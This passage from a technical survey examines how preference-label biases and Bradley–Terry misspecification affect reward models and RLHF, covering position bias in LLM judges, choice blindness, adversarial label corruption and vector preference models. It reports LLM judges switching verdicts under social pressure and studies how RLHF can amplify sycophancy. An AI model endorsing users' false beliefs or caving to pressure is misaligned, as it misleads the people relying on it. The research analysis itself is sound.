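Suppose b is 2, so annotators choose the first of two equally good responses 88% of the time. Suppose also that A is truly 1 point better than B. If A always comes first, a model fitted without b scores A 3 points above B. If B always comes first, the model scores B 1 point above A.

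Showing each pair equally often in both orders prevents the reversal, but the fitted gaps are still too small.

| True gap | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 |

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *OSCAR* that this shrinkage occurs for every nonzero b. Let D be the share of equally good pairs on which the annotator picks the first response, minus the share on which they pick the second. For small gaps, balancing multiplies the fitted gap by about 1 − D². An annotator who picks the first response 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so small gaps shrink to 36% of their true size. Balancing cancels the part of the error proportional to b but leaves a part proportional to b², which is negligible for weak biases (about 1% at b = 0.2) and large for strong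 ones. The cancellation also requires balance within each pair, which equal totals across the dataset don't guarantee.

When b is constant, balanced labels behave like labels from a different link function, so Sun and colleagues' order argument still applies. However, the gaps shrink unevenly, and no single β restores them. The product rule also fails: from two preferences of 61%, it gives 71% for the pair that is 2 points apart, but the true figure is 74%.

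A developer can remove the shrinkage by recording the order and fitting b along with the scores, but not if the dataset stores only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, instead of the probabilities, also removes it. In the first row, the log-odds are 3 and −1, which average to the true gap of 1. This method needs many labels on the same pair in each order, which are cheap to collect from LLM judges but not from people.

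### When the effect differs between pairs

Both corrections for a balanced dataset are easiest when b is the same for every pair. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, B is 1 point better than C, and order has no effect on either comparison. Annotators choose the better response 73% of the time in each. If A and C are long and hard to compare, so that b is 4 for that pair, A beats C only 56% of the time after balancing. No set of scores can reproduce all three figures with a single link function, even though the responses have true scores.

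A position effect does more harm when its size depends on which response comes first. Suppose B is half a point better than A, but A is so long that annotators who read it first tend to skim B. A gains 2 points from coming first, while B gains nothing. A then wins 82% of comparisons when it is first and 38% when it is second. If each order is used equally often, A wins 60% overall, so the labels favor the worse response. Averaging the log-odds also ranks A above B. The two win rates aren't enough to determine a score gap and two separate position effects, so a learner can't distinguish this case from a real preference for A. Such errors on several pairs can also produce a preference cycle.

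### Position bias in LLM judges

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measured constant and pair-specific effects in one current judge, the language model gpt-6-luna. The model played students with particular tastes and chose between answers from two AI tutors. It judged each pair in both orders and with both assignments of the labels "A" and "B", four times in each version.

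The constant effects were modest. The judge favored the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds, depending on the group of students, so it would choose the first of two equally good answers 56% to 62% of the time. By the 1 − D² formula, an order effect of this size shrinks small gaps by at most 6%. The judge also favored the label "A" by 0.13 to 0.23 in log-odds.

The pair-specific effects were larger. The log-odds from the two orders correlated at only 0.65 to 0.72, compared with about 0.9 for the two labelings, and the same answer came out ahead in all four versions on just 54% to 55% of pairs. Random variation between repeated answers was too small to explain this. Puech and colleagues average the log-odds over the four versions and note that this removes the constant leans but not the disagreement specific to each comparison. The averages were more reliable for a student's overall taste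 in tutors (0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect) than for how that taste changed from one question to the next (0.82 to 0.87). A reward model has to learn the second kind of judgment, about particular responses to particular prompts.

Other judges have much stronger constant effects. Liu and colleagues reanalyzed 65,208 judgments from four datasets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pairs in both orders, while Llama 4 Scout strongly favored the second. To test the shrinkage formula, Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position effect on one set of questions. They then used other questions to estimate how strongly the judge responds to quality, including the position effect in one fit and leaving it out of the other. The ratio of the two estimates closely followed 1 − D² across 15 judges. They left out three judges with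 extreme position effects, for which one of the fits showed no response to quality.

Their correction, OSCAR, gives each judge a position term, a length term and a term for favoring models from its own family. The position term matters most. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions, it reduced the average loss on held-out LLM verdicts by 16%. It also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place among six models, which matches the ranking from 1,689 human votes. But it improved predictions of those votes by only 1.5%, so most of the gain comes from describing the judges better rather than from bringing the scores closer to people's preferences. OSCAR also assumes that each judge's position effect is constant, which the results for gpt-6-luna contradict.

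The direction of the bias also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), claude-sonnet-4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. *PerSo* (2026) tested 15 models on a task about persuasion, and 12 of them chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. A rate near 50% rules out a large bias toward the same position on every pair, but a judge could still favor the first response on half the pairs and the second on the rest.

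The order of the responses affects how accurate an LLM judge appears. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the response humans chose came first and 69.3% when it came second.

### Position bias in people

There is much less evidence about human annotators. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports that people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, but if the order was randomized after they voted, the figure would be 50% whatever their bias. *PerSo* reports how often its human annotators chose each option, but the correct answer was usually second, so a tendency to choose the second option could simply reflect accuracy.

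An option's position can strongly affect people's choices without their knowing it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) describes an older experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Position should matter most when the items are identical, because quality can't guide the choice. The effect may be small for responses that differ clearly. Measuring it would require showing the same pairs to different annotators in opposite orders and recording the order.

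### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether annotators notice when their answers are switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four trials, the page showed the response that the person had rejected.

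Participants detected only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. In 21% of the swap trials, the justification described the content of the swapped response. One participant praised an answer as "specific and accurate" even though it called Lucifer a planet. In another 34.5%, the justification fitted the response the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match to either.

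Wu takes this as evidence that annotators construct their preferences while answering. The results show that people remember their choices poorly or don't object to a mistake, but the swap came after the original label was recorded. Annotators were never asked to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a second label would differ from the first. Some justifications fit the original choice, which suggests that some preferences survived the swap.

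Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. Two annotators who followed Bradley–Terry exactly would agree this often if every pair had a score gap of 0.73, so the low rate can occur without constructed preferences.

Wu then ran a similar test on 15 LLM judges, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the other response. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The judges still had their earlier answers in context. When the first answer was only a letter, without reasoning, acceptance rose significantly for four judges, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges almost always detected the error with or without the reasoning.

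### What swapped labels do to a reward model

To see how much label errors matter, Wu trained reward models on the same Anthropic data after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of pairs. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters took 33%. Accuracy on the original test labels changed little, dropping for the smaller model by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

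This is roughly what Bradley–Terry predicts, although Wu presents it as a hidden failure. Swapping a random share s of labels multiplies small score gaps by 1 − 2s, which would halve them at s = 25%. As long as s is below 50%, the majority label for each pair stays the same, so the order doesn't change if there are enough labels. These results are therefore a concern only for methods that use the size of the gaps.

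Errors on close pairs did far more damage. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels. A model trained on pure noise differed on 44%. But the test reversed every close pair, and an annotator with no stable preference would reverse about half of them.

Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection with up to 64 responses per prompt, and judged the selected responses with the clean reward model. With half the labels swapped, selection was no better than picking a response at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with N, so a developer who watches only the score that training optimizes would miss the problem. The corrupted model also tended to give longer responses higher scores.

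### Anchors and shifting standards

An anchor is something an annotator sees beforehand that pulls a later judgment toward it, such as an earlier response, a displayed score or someone else's opinion. Its effect on a pairwise label depends on whether it changes the annotator's opinion of one response or both. If an anchor lowers the annotator's opinion of responses A and B by the same amount, the difference between their scores stays the same.

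Chatbot Arena provides a large test of an anchor that affects both responses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes between models that did not change from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or call both bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than 2023 newcomers had been. The trend remained after controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty.

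They explain this with a threshold that rises as people get used to better AI. A voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks the better one. Consistent with this, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The threshold seems to move slowly. The platform chose which models voters saw, and those who had just seen strong models were no harsher in their next comparison.

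The result supports pairwise labels over absolute ratings, as long as developers handle "both are bad" votes carefully. Suppose the stronger model wins 70% of decisive votes, and a developer counts each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. If those votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total, the fitted gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 0.70 to 0.63, even though nobody's preference between the models has changed. Chen and colleagues propose correcting each month's absolute verdicts using the trend on other pairs of unchanged models, which removed most of the drift.

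The bias from a suggestion that favors one response doesn't cancel out. After 13 LLM judges had chosen, Wu told them that the other response was "much better" and that they should reconsider. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time, and even judges that had reliably corrected a calm false claim about their choice switched under this pressure. An ordinary labeling prompt contains no such pressure, but a judge that sees a user's opinion of the two responses could report that opinion as its own preference.

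Wu cites earlier choice-blindness studies in which participants justified a choice between faces that they had not made, then carried the changed preference into later choices. In another study, falsifying people's answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. Showing annotators a model's suggested label before they decide might have a similar effect, though judging two answers is a different task from choosing a face or a party.

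### Preferences that form when someone asks

Anchors and order effects may distort a true preference, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no stable preference to distort. They draw on decades of psychology research showing that people choose differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when it has a "10% mortality rate", and that they may choose one option in a direct comparison yet rate the other higher.

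Their own evidence comes from ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, ratings for equivalent prompts with different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

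Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because those annotators gave lower harm ratings on average. The paper concludes that inconsistency biases the ratings in one direction rather than adding symmetric noise. Part of the link between inconsistency and low ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ratings can also vary for reasons that would cancel out in a comparison, as the Arena votes show.

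The main reply is that an unstable preference can still be useful. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that the same model can't distinguish weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that depend on features such as wording and order, which a reward model shouldn't learn.

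The reply can be made exact. Let c stand for the context, meaning the order, the wording and whatever else surrounds the question, and let ρ be the distribution of contexts. The target is then

$$\bar P(A\succ B)=\mathbb E_{c\sim\rho}\big[P(A\succ B\mid c)\big].$$

This average always exists, but it depends on ρ. For order, showing each response first half the time is a natural choice because there is no reason to favor either one, but wording has no such default. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A when the instructions ask which response is more helpful, and 30% do when they ask which is more accurate. If both versions are equally common, A wins 60% of the time. If four-fifths of the labels come from the accuracy version, A wins only 42% of the time. Collecting more labels makes either figure more precise, but it doesn't show which one the policy should follow.

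LLM judges are sensitive to wording too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which words such as "more" and "less" in equivalent math questions pushed models' answers toward the word used. The questions have correct answers, so this effect is an error. When annotators are asked which response is better, a change of wording may also change what they are judging.

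The table sorts the effects by what happens as the number of labels grows.

| Effect | Type | Result with unlimited labels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips, or coin flips by annotators with no preference | Noise | Smaller gaps, same order | More labels for the order, a model of the errors for the gaps |
| Constant lean to one position, balanced order | Noise in the order, bias in the gaps | Unevenly smaller gaps, same order | Record the order and fit a position term |
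| Constant lean, unbalanced order | Bias | The order can reverse | Balance each pair |
| Lean that depends on which response comes first | Bias | The order can reverse even after balancing | Find and model the cause |
| Standard that rises for both responses | Bias in ratings | Little effect on decisive comparisons | Compare pairs, or correct ratings with fixed examples |
| Suggestion that favors one response | Bias | The order can reverse | Hide it until the annotator has chosen |
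| Wording that changes what annotators value | No single target | The order depends on the mix of wordings | Choose the question or the mix deliberately |

To find out which rows apply to their data, developers can repeat a small subset of items at a later date, in the other order and with different wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. If the repeated labels differ at random, collecting more labels is a reasonable response. If they change with the wording, developers have to decide what they want annotators to judge before training on the labels.

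## How guarantees degrade as the misfit grows

A small violation of Bradley–Terry usually does little harm, because a slightly wrong model predicts almost the same labels as the right one. But some error remains no matter how many labels developers collect, and training can magnify it. The harm depends on the kind of violation and on whether the trained policy favors responses that the fitted reward scores incorrectly.

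### A wrong link function

In the mildest case, true scores exist but the learner assumes the wrong curve from score gaps to preference probabilities. The learned scores still rank the responses correctly if annotators compare all pairs equally often and the learner can give each response any score. If response A has a higher true score than B, then A beats any other response more often than B does, as long as the true curve is increasing. A therefore has more total wins, and the fit gives the response with more wins the higher score. The same argument works if both responses in each pair are independent draws from one language model.

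The argument fails when responses face different opponents, as in the earlier Thurstone example, where a response with a true score of 1.9 ranked above one with a true score of 2. Even when the responses are ranked correctly, the gaps between their scores are wrong, which matters under a KL penalty.

One remedy is to learn the link from chains of comparisons in the data. If annotators choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the two score gaps must be equal, so the rate for A over C is the link's value at twice that gap. A rate of 88% fits the logistic link, and 89% fits Thurstone's. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* proves that, with enough variety in such chains, the labels determine the true scores up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. Any other score gaps that fit the labels would have to be an increasing function m of the true gaps with m(u + v) = m(u)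 + m(v), so m can only multiply the true gaps by a positive constant.

The labels can't determine the scale, because doubling every score and stretching the link to match changes nothing. The method therefore replaces the penalty weight β with a fixed limit on how far the policy may move from the starting model. The resulting policy π̂ then differs from the best one, π\*, by at most

$$\|\hat\pi-\pi^*\|_1\;\le\;C\,\rho ,$$

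where ρ is the root-mean-square error in the learned scores after the best rescaling and shift. The theorem shows that C is finite but not how large it is. It also requires every response that the starting model can produce to have at least some fixed probability, which for long texts would have to be extremely small.

The simplest version of the method pairs each candidate policy with the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the best policy as the data grow, but the theorem gives no rate. Two other versions, one with a smoothed curve and one based on ranking, have rates that depend on the complexity of the policy class. The paper presents its experiments, on synthetic data and on a Qwen3 language model trained with UltraFeedback, as proofs of concept.

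All three versions still require a true reward, a policy class that contains the best policy, and the same link function for every pair of responses. The last condition fails if people tell similar responses apart more sharply than unrelated ones, as they seem to on Chatbot Arena.

### Voting on small changes to the policy

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) estimates neither the link nor the reward. Its algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and generates responses from the old and new versions. Annotators vote on which version's responses are better, and the algorithm moves the parameters toward the winner. The link must be smooth, increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

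The guarantee concerns the slope of the average reward with respect to the parameters, which is zero at the best policy but also at merely local optima and at other flat points that are not optima at all. After T updates with N votes each, the expected size of this slope is at most of order

$$\sqrt d\,\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\frac{\sqrt H}{D^{1/4}}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, H the largest possible reward, σ′(0) the slope of the link at zero, and D the number of responses from each version that an annotator judges together. Halving the second term takes 16 times as many votes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, √d is about 89,000, so the bound says little about large language models.

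The last term doesn't shrink with more updates or more votes. When annotators compare a single response from each version, the version that wins more often may have the lower average reward. Suppose one version's responses always earn 2, while the other's earn 0 in 60% of cases and 10 in the other 40%. Under the logistic link, the first wins 53% of comparisons, although the second earns 4 on average. Judging large batches would reveal the difference, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be unable to average accurately over many responses.

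### A reward class that misses the truth

When the reward class can't express the true reward, the cost depends on where the fitted reward is wrong. Let r\* be the true reward, r̂ the fitted one, and e = r̂ − r\* the error. Under the usual objective with penalty weight β, training on r̂ gives a policy π̂ whose shortfall from the best policy is exactly β KL(π̂ ‖ π\*). Substituting the formulas for the two policies gives

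$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[e]+\beta\log\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-e/\beta}\big]\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e)}{2\beta},$$

where the approximation holds for small errors. The variance is within each prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores costs nothing.

This variance refers to the trained policy's responses, while the labels usually describe the starting model's. If training multiplies the probability of any response by at most C, then

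$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e).$$

These bounds are usually a squared error on the data multiplied by a coverage factor for the trained policy. More labels remove the sampling part of the squared error but not the part that comes from the reward class.

In the earlier example of two rewards with the same order, β is 1 and the fitted reward overrates B by 1.5 points. The error variance under the starting model is 0.47 and C is 3.2, so the bound on the loss is 0.76. The actual loss is 0.27.

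A much smaller average error can do much more harm. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses is truly 2 points worse than the rest, but the fitted reward scores it 10 points above them. The error variance is only 0.014, but with β = 1 the trained policy produces that response 69% of the time, so C is about 6,900. The error would barely raise the held-out loss, because this response almost never appears in the comparisons.

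Some misfit is harmless because comparisons cancel it. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare two learners that see numerical rewards. One predicts each reward separately, and the other predicts the differences between rewards for the same prompt. They assume that the true reward is a function in the learner's class plus an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt. For a finite class, their error bound for separate prediction includes twice the squared approximation error, which doesn't shrink with more data, but their bound for predicting differences has no such term.

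For example, suppose detailed answers are always 1 point better than concise ones, scoring 9 against 8 on easy prompts and 2 against 1 on hard prompts. The rewards in the class depend only on whether an answer is detailed. If 10% of answers to easy prompts and 90% of answers to hard prompts are detailed, the average score is 2.7 for detailed answers and 7.3 for concise ones. Predicting each answer's score separately would therefore favor concise answers, even though every score difference within a prompt correctly favors detailed ones.

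For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues find that taking differences removes this bias but can increase the variance of the estimate, depending on how much the features of responses to the same prompt differ. Their guarantee for differences also doesn't cover a class that can't correctly represent the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, which is the kind of misfit that matters for RLHF.

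A stronger condition removes the need for a coverage factor. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some reward in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. The variance of its error is then at most ζ² under any policy, so by the formula above, training on that reward loses at most ζ²/(2β). With ζ = β = 0.1, this bound is 0.05.

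A learner still has to find such a reward. Hong and colleagues study a learner that chooses responses and observes a noisy numerical reward for each. Their guarantee adds an explicit term for ζ and reduces to the standard one when ζ is zero, but their main algorithms require the value of ζ in advance. Maximum likelihood on fixed preference labels may not find such a reward, because it minimizes the average error on the compared pairs rather than the largest error anywhere.

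### Corrupted labels

Labels can also be wrong because someone changed them. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, consider an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then sets up to a share α of the labels at will. The original labels follow Bradley–Terry with a linear reward. If the true weights lie within a distance Γ of the estimate, measured on the compared pairs, a cautious policy loses at most

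$$2\sqrt3\;\Gamma\,\sqrt{d\,\kappa}$$

relative to a target policy. Here d is the number of features, and κ measures how poorly the data cover the target policy's responses.

Random sampling error in Γ shrinks as the dataset grows, but the error from an adversary does not. If α is 5% and annotators appear to split evenly between two responses, the true preference for the first could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, which puts the score gap between −0.20 and 0.20. No method can then determine which response is better, however many labels it has. The bound multiplies this permanent part of Γ by √(dκ), and with 4,096 features, √d alone is 64.

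An adversary can also concentrate the changes on one topic. With 100,000 labels and α = 1%, changing 1,000 labels is enough to overturn every judgment about a topic that makes up 1% of the data, while 99% of all labels remain accurate.

Random errors are less damaging. If each label flips with a known probability s, a true preference of p appears as s + (1 − 2s)p, and the learner can invert this formula to recover p. Some systems flip labels deliberately to protect annotators' privacy. Zhou and colleagues show that an adversary who changes labels does more damage after this flipping than before it. If s is 25%, inverting the formula doubles any deviation in the observed preference, so changing 5% of the labels after the flipping can shift the estimated preference by 10 percentage points, compared with 5 points if they are changed beforehand.

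### A fitted reward that reverses the average preference

In a more severe case, preferences form a cycle and no true reward exists. Some guarantees then use another standard, such as distortion, which compares average utilities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) instead ask whether the fitted reward at least points in the same direction as the preferences. They study sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief.

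They average the log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one, over responses the starting model would produce. If Bradley–Terry holds, this average equals the mean fitted score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. Otherwise, the average and the score difference can have opposite signs. In their counterexample, responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user.

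| Agreeing response | Starting probability | Beats c (starting probability 30%) | Beats d (starting probability 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b | 50% | 35.6% | 98.0% |

Response d also beats c 94.4% of the time, which completes a cycle of b over d, d over c, and c over b. The average log-odds favor agreement by 0.316. But the fitted scores are 0.145 for c, 0.024 for b, −0.274 for a and −0.281 for d, so on average the fitted reward favors correction by 0.066. Training reduces the share of agreeing responses from 60% to 58% with β = 1, and to 33% with β = 0.1. Swapping the names of the two groups gives an equally valid example in which training increases sycophancy even though the average log-odds favor correction.

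Agreeing responses win only 48.4% of their comparisons with correcting ones, so the fitted reward, like the win rate, favors correcting. The average log-odds favor agreeing because of one lopsided pair, in which b beats d 98% of the time. When no consistent reward exists, the direction of people's preferences depends on which average we choose.

Win rates and mean scores can disagree even when Bradley–Terry holds, so a mismatch between them is not evidence that the model is wrong. For example, suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat every correction 70% of the time, and the other 10% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing responses then win 63% of comparisons overall but have a lower mean score than corrections.

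Shapira and colleagues also prove that a small misfit can't reverse the sign. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities for pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, and suppose that all true and fitted probabilities for these pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{fitted mean gap}\;\ge\;\text{average log-odds}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)} .$$

In the counterexample, δ is 0.02, so this bound rules out a reversal only if the average error is below 0.6 percentage points, but the actual error is about 17 points. Lopsided preferences make the bound's condition harder to meet, because near 0% or 100% a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in score.

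Developers can check the learned reward directly instead of relying on the average log-odds. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy as N grew, and on the others it reduced it. However, the two kinds of answer came from different system instructions, so the scores may partly reflect style.

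### Does any misfit cause a jump in the number of labels?

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), claims that even a tiny misfit has a large effect, contrary to what the previous results suggest. Let n be the number of items to rank, Δ the smallest score gap, and γ the largest difference between a true preference probability and the one implied by the best-fitting reward. According to the thesis, the number of labels needed is of order n log n/Δ² when γ is zero, but at least of order n²/γ² when γ is positive.

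A simple argument contradicts this claim for small γ. If we generate two datasets from the same random numbers, one with the true preferences and one with the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, each label differs between them with probability at most γ. In Guo's simulation with 500 items, the learner needed 19,412 comparisons when Bradley–Terry held. If γ were 10⁻⁷, two datasets of that size would be identical at least 99.8% of the time, so a method that recovers the order from one would almost always recover it from the other. The claimed bound, ignoring constants, would require 2.5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons.

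Guo adds that the jump describes what happens as n grows without limit, and that for a finite number of items the change happens at a misfit of about Δ/n. With 500 items and a gap Δ of 0.05, that is 0.0001. At that misfit, at most two of the 19,412 labels would differ on average, too few to explain a jump to around 10¹³ comparisons.

There is no jump at any γ for the reward that maximum likelihood approaches. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, that reward ranks items by their total wins whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. A learner can therefore recover the ranking by counting wins, which takes on the order of n log n/Δ² labels when the range of scores is limited.

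The thesis reaches a different answer partly because its two regimes involve different tasks. When Bradley–Terry holds, the goal is to order the items. The upper bound for the other regime comes from comparing every pair about log n/γ² times to estimate each pair's win rate to within about γ, so γ is the desired accuracy there. This task is much larger, with n(n − 1)/2 unknown probabilities instead of n − 1 score differences. The resulting estimates also don't settle the order of two items if their win rates differ by less than γ.

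The sketched proof of the lower bound has separate problems. It considers both orders of two neighboring items and an adversary who controls a share γ of the preferences. The proof includes the claim that the adversary makes comparisons involving neither item uninformative. But swapping the scores of two items never changes comparisons between other items, even under Bradley–Terry, so this step doesn't create a difference between the regimes.

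The sketch also bounds the information in each useful comparison by a constant times Δ²/γ² and the share of useful comparisons by 4/n. Ordering all the items takes information proportional to n, so these bounds imply that the number of comparisons needed is at least of order n²γ²/Δ², not n²/γ². This lower bound goes to zero with γ, so it doesn't imply a jump. Comparing two nearly identical datasets rules out a jump, so the longer proof in the thesis's appendix cannot establish one either.

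In Guo's simulations, a misfit of 0.01 raised the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 with 100 items, and from 19,412 to 387,241 with 500. But as the thesis notes, measurements at a positive misfit can't confirm a jump at zero.

The thesis also concludes that real preference data are well within the more demanding regime, because it infers a γ of about 0.08 from how often annotators agree. But disagreement doesn't measure misfit. If everyone follows Bradley–Terry with a score gap of 1, annotators still choose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time, even though γ is zero.

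A related claim is that misfit causes an error of order γ in DPO but only of order γ² in two-stage RLHF. This claim relies on the reward class containing a function within order γ² of the true reward, but training won't necessarily select that function. Two-stage RLHF and DPO fit the same logistic loss to the same labels, so both methods approach the same biased reward if their function classes are flexible enough.

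### What survives each violation

| Violation | Guarantee that survives | Error that more labels don't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong link, all pairs compared equally often | The order of the true scores, if the class is flexible | Wrong gaps between scores |
| Wrong link, uneven comparisons | Convergence to the best-fitting reward | Wrong gaps, and possibly a wrong order |
| Unknown link, learned from the data | Convergence to the best policy within a divergence limit | None, if the policy class contains that policy and all pairs share one link |
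| Unknown link, votes on policy changes | A policy where the average reward has a small slope, which need not be near an optimum | A term of order √(dH)/D^(1/4) for batches of D responses |
| Misfit that depends only on the prompt | The usual guarantee, if the learner uses differences within prompts | None |
| Misfit between responses to one prompt | Small loss where the data cover the trained policy | For small errors, about C/(2β) times the squared approximation error |
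| Adversary changes a share α of labels | Bounded loss for linear rewards | An error that depends on α, multiplied by a coverage factor |
| No consistent reward | Near-optimality as measured by the best-fitting reward | Loss relative to a true reward is undefined, and the fitted reward can oppose the average log-odds |

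## Whether replacing the model improves trained systems

Measuring how much a wrong preference model harms a trained system takes experiments, because theorems can only bound the harm. A fair test would train two systems from the same base model with the same labels, computing budget and optimizer, and change only the preference model. People would then choose between the two systems' responses without knowing which system wrote which. Researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs, and check that neither system wins just by writing longer answers.

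### A vector for each response

A network that reads two responses together can represent cycles, but it has to evaluate every pair separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model (GPM) that evaluates each response only once. It gives each response a vector instead of a score. With two numbers per response, so that A is (a₁, a₂) and B is (b₁, b₂), the model is

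$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\lambda\,(a_1b_2-a_2b_1)\big),$$

where the scale λ depends on the prompt. Longer vectors add one such term for each pair of coordinates.

The product is skew-symmetric, so swapping A and B only changes its sign, and the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1. If a₂ and b₂ are both 1, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry with scores λa₁ and λb₁. Other vectors can produce cycles. For example, if three vectors of length 1 point 120 degrees apart and λ is 0.8, each response beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, which reproduces the cycle of two-thirds majorities.

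Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2k numbers can reproduce any table of preferences among k responses, but their experiments use only two to eight numbers, which limits what the model can represent. Two numbers cannot represent a three-response cycle plus a fourth response that beats all three, because everything a vector beats lies on one side of it, while the members of a cycle surround the origin. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this and adds that, for any fixed number of vector entries, some cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members. That claim can only concern cycles with specified results between non-neighboring members, since four numbers are enough to represent a simple cycle of any length and a response that beats every member. To address the limitation, the paper adds an ordinary score difference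 to the GPM's product, so that overall quality and cycles have separate terms.

### Cycles, benchmarks and trained policies

To test whether the GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated responses for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following. They switched criteria from one pair to the next so that the labels formed cycles. The GPM predicted 100% of the labels correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63%. The paper compares the lower figures to random guessing, but a ranking can agree with at most two of the three labels in a cycle, so no scalar reward could exceed 67%. The experiment shows that the GPM can learn cycles, but not that annotators produce them, because these cycles came from switching criteria.

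The GPM also did better on RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs an accepted response with a rejected one. After training on the same set of about 80,000 pairs, the GPM scored 82.3% with Gemma 2B, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the GPM scored 91.9% and Bradley–Terry 90.6%. The GPM's ability to represent cycles can't explain these gains, because a scalar reward can get every pair right when each prompt has only one pair. The extra outputs may help the network generalize or make training easier. With Llama, the GPM's average ranged from 90.2% to 91.9% depending on design choices unrelated to cycles, such as whether to fix the vectors' length, and three of 16 versions scored below Bradley–Terry.

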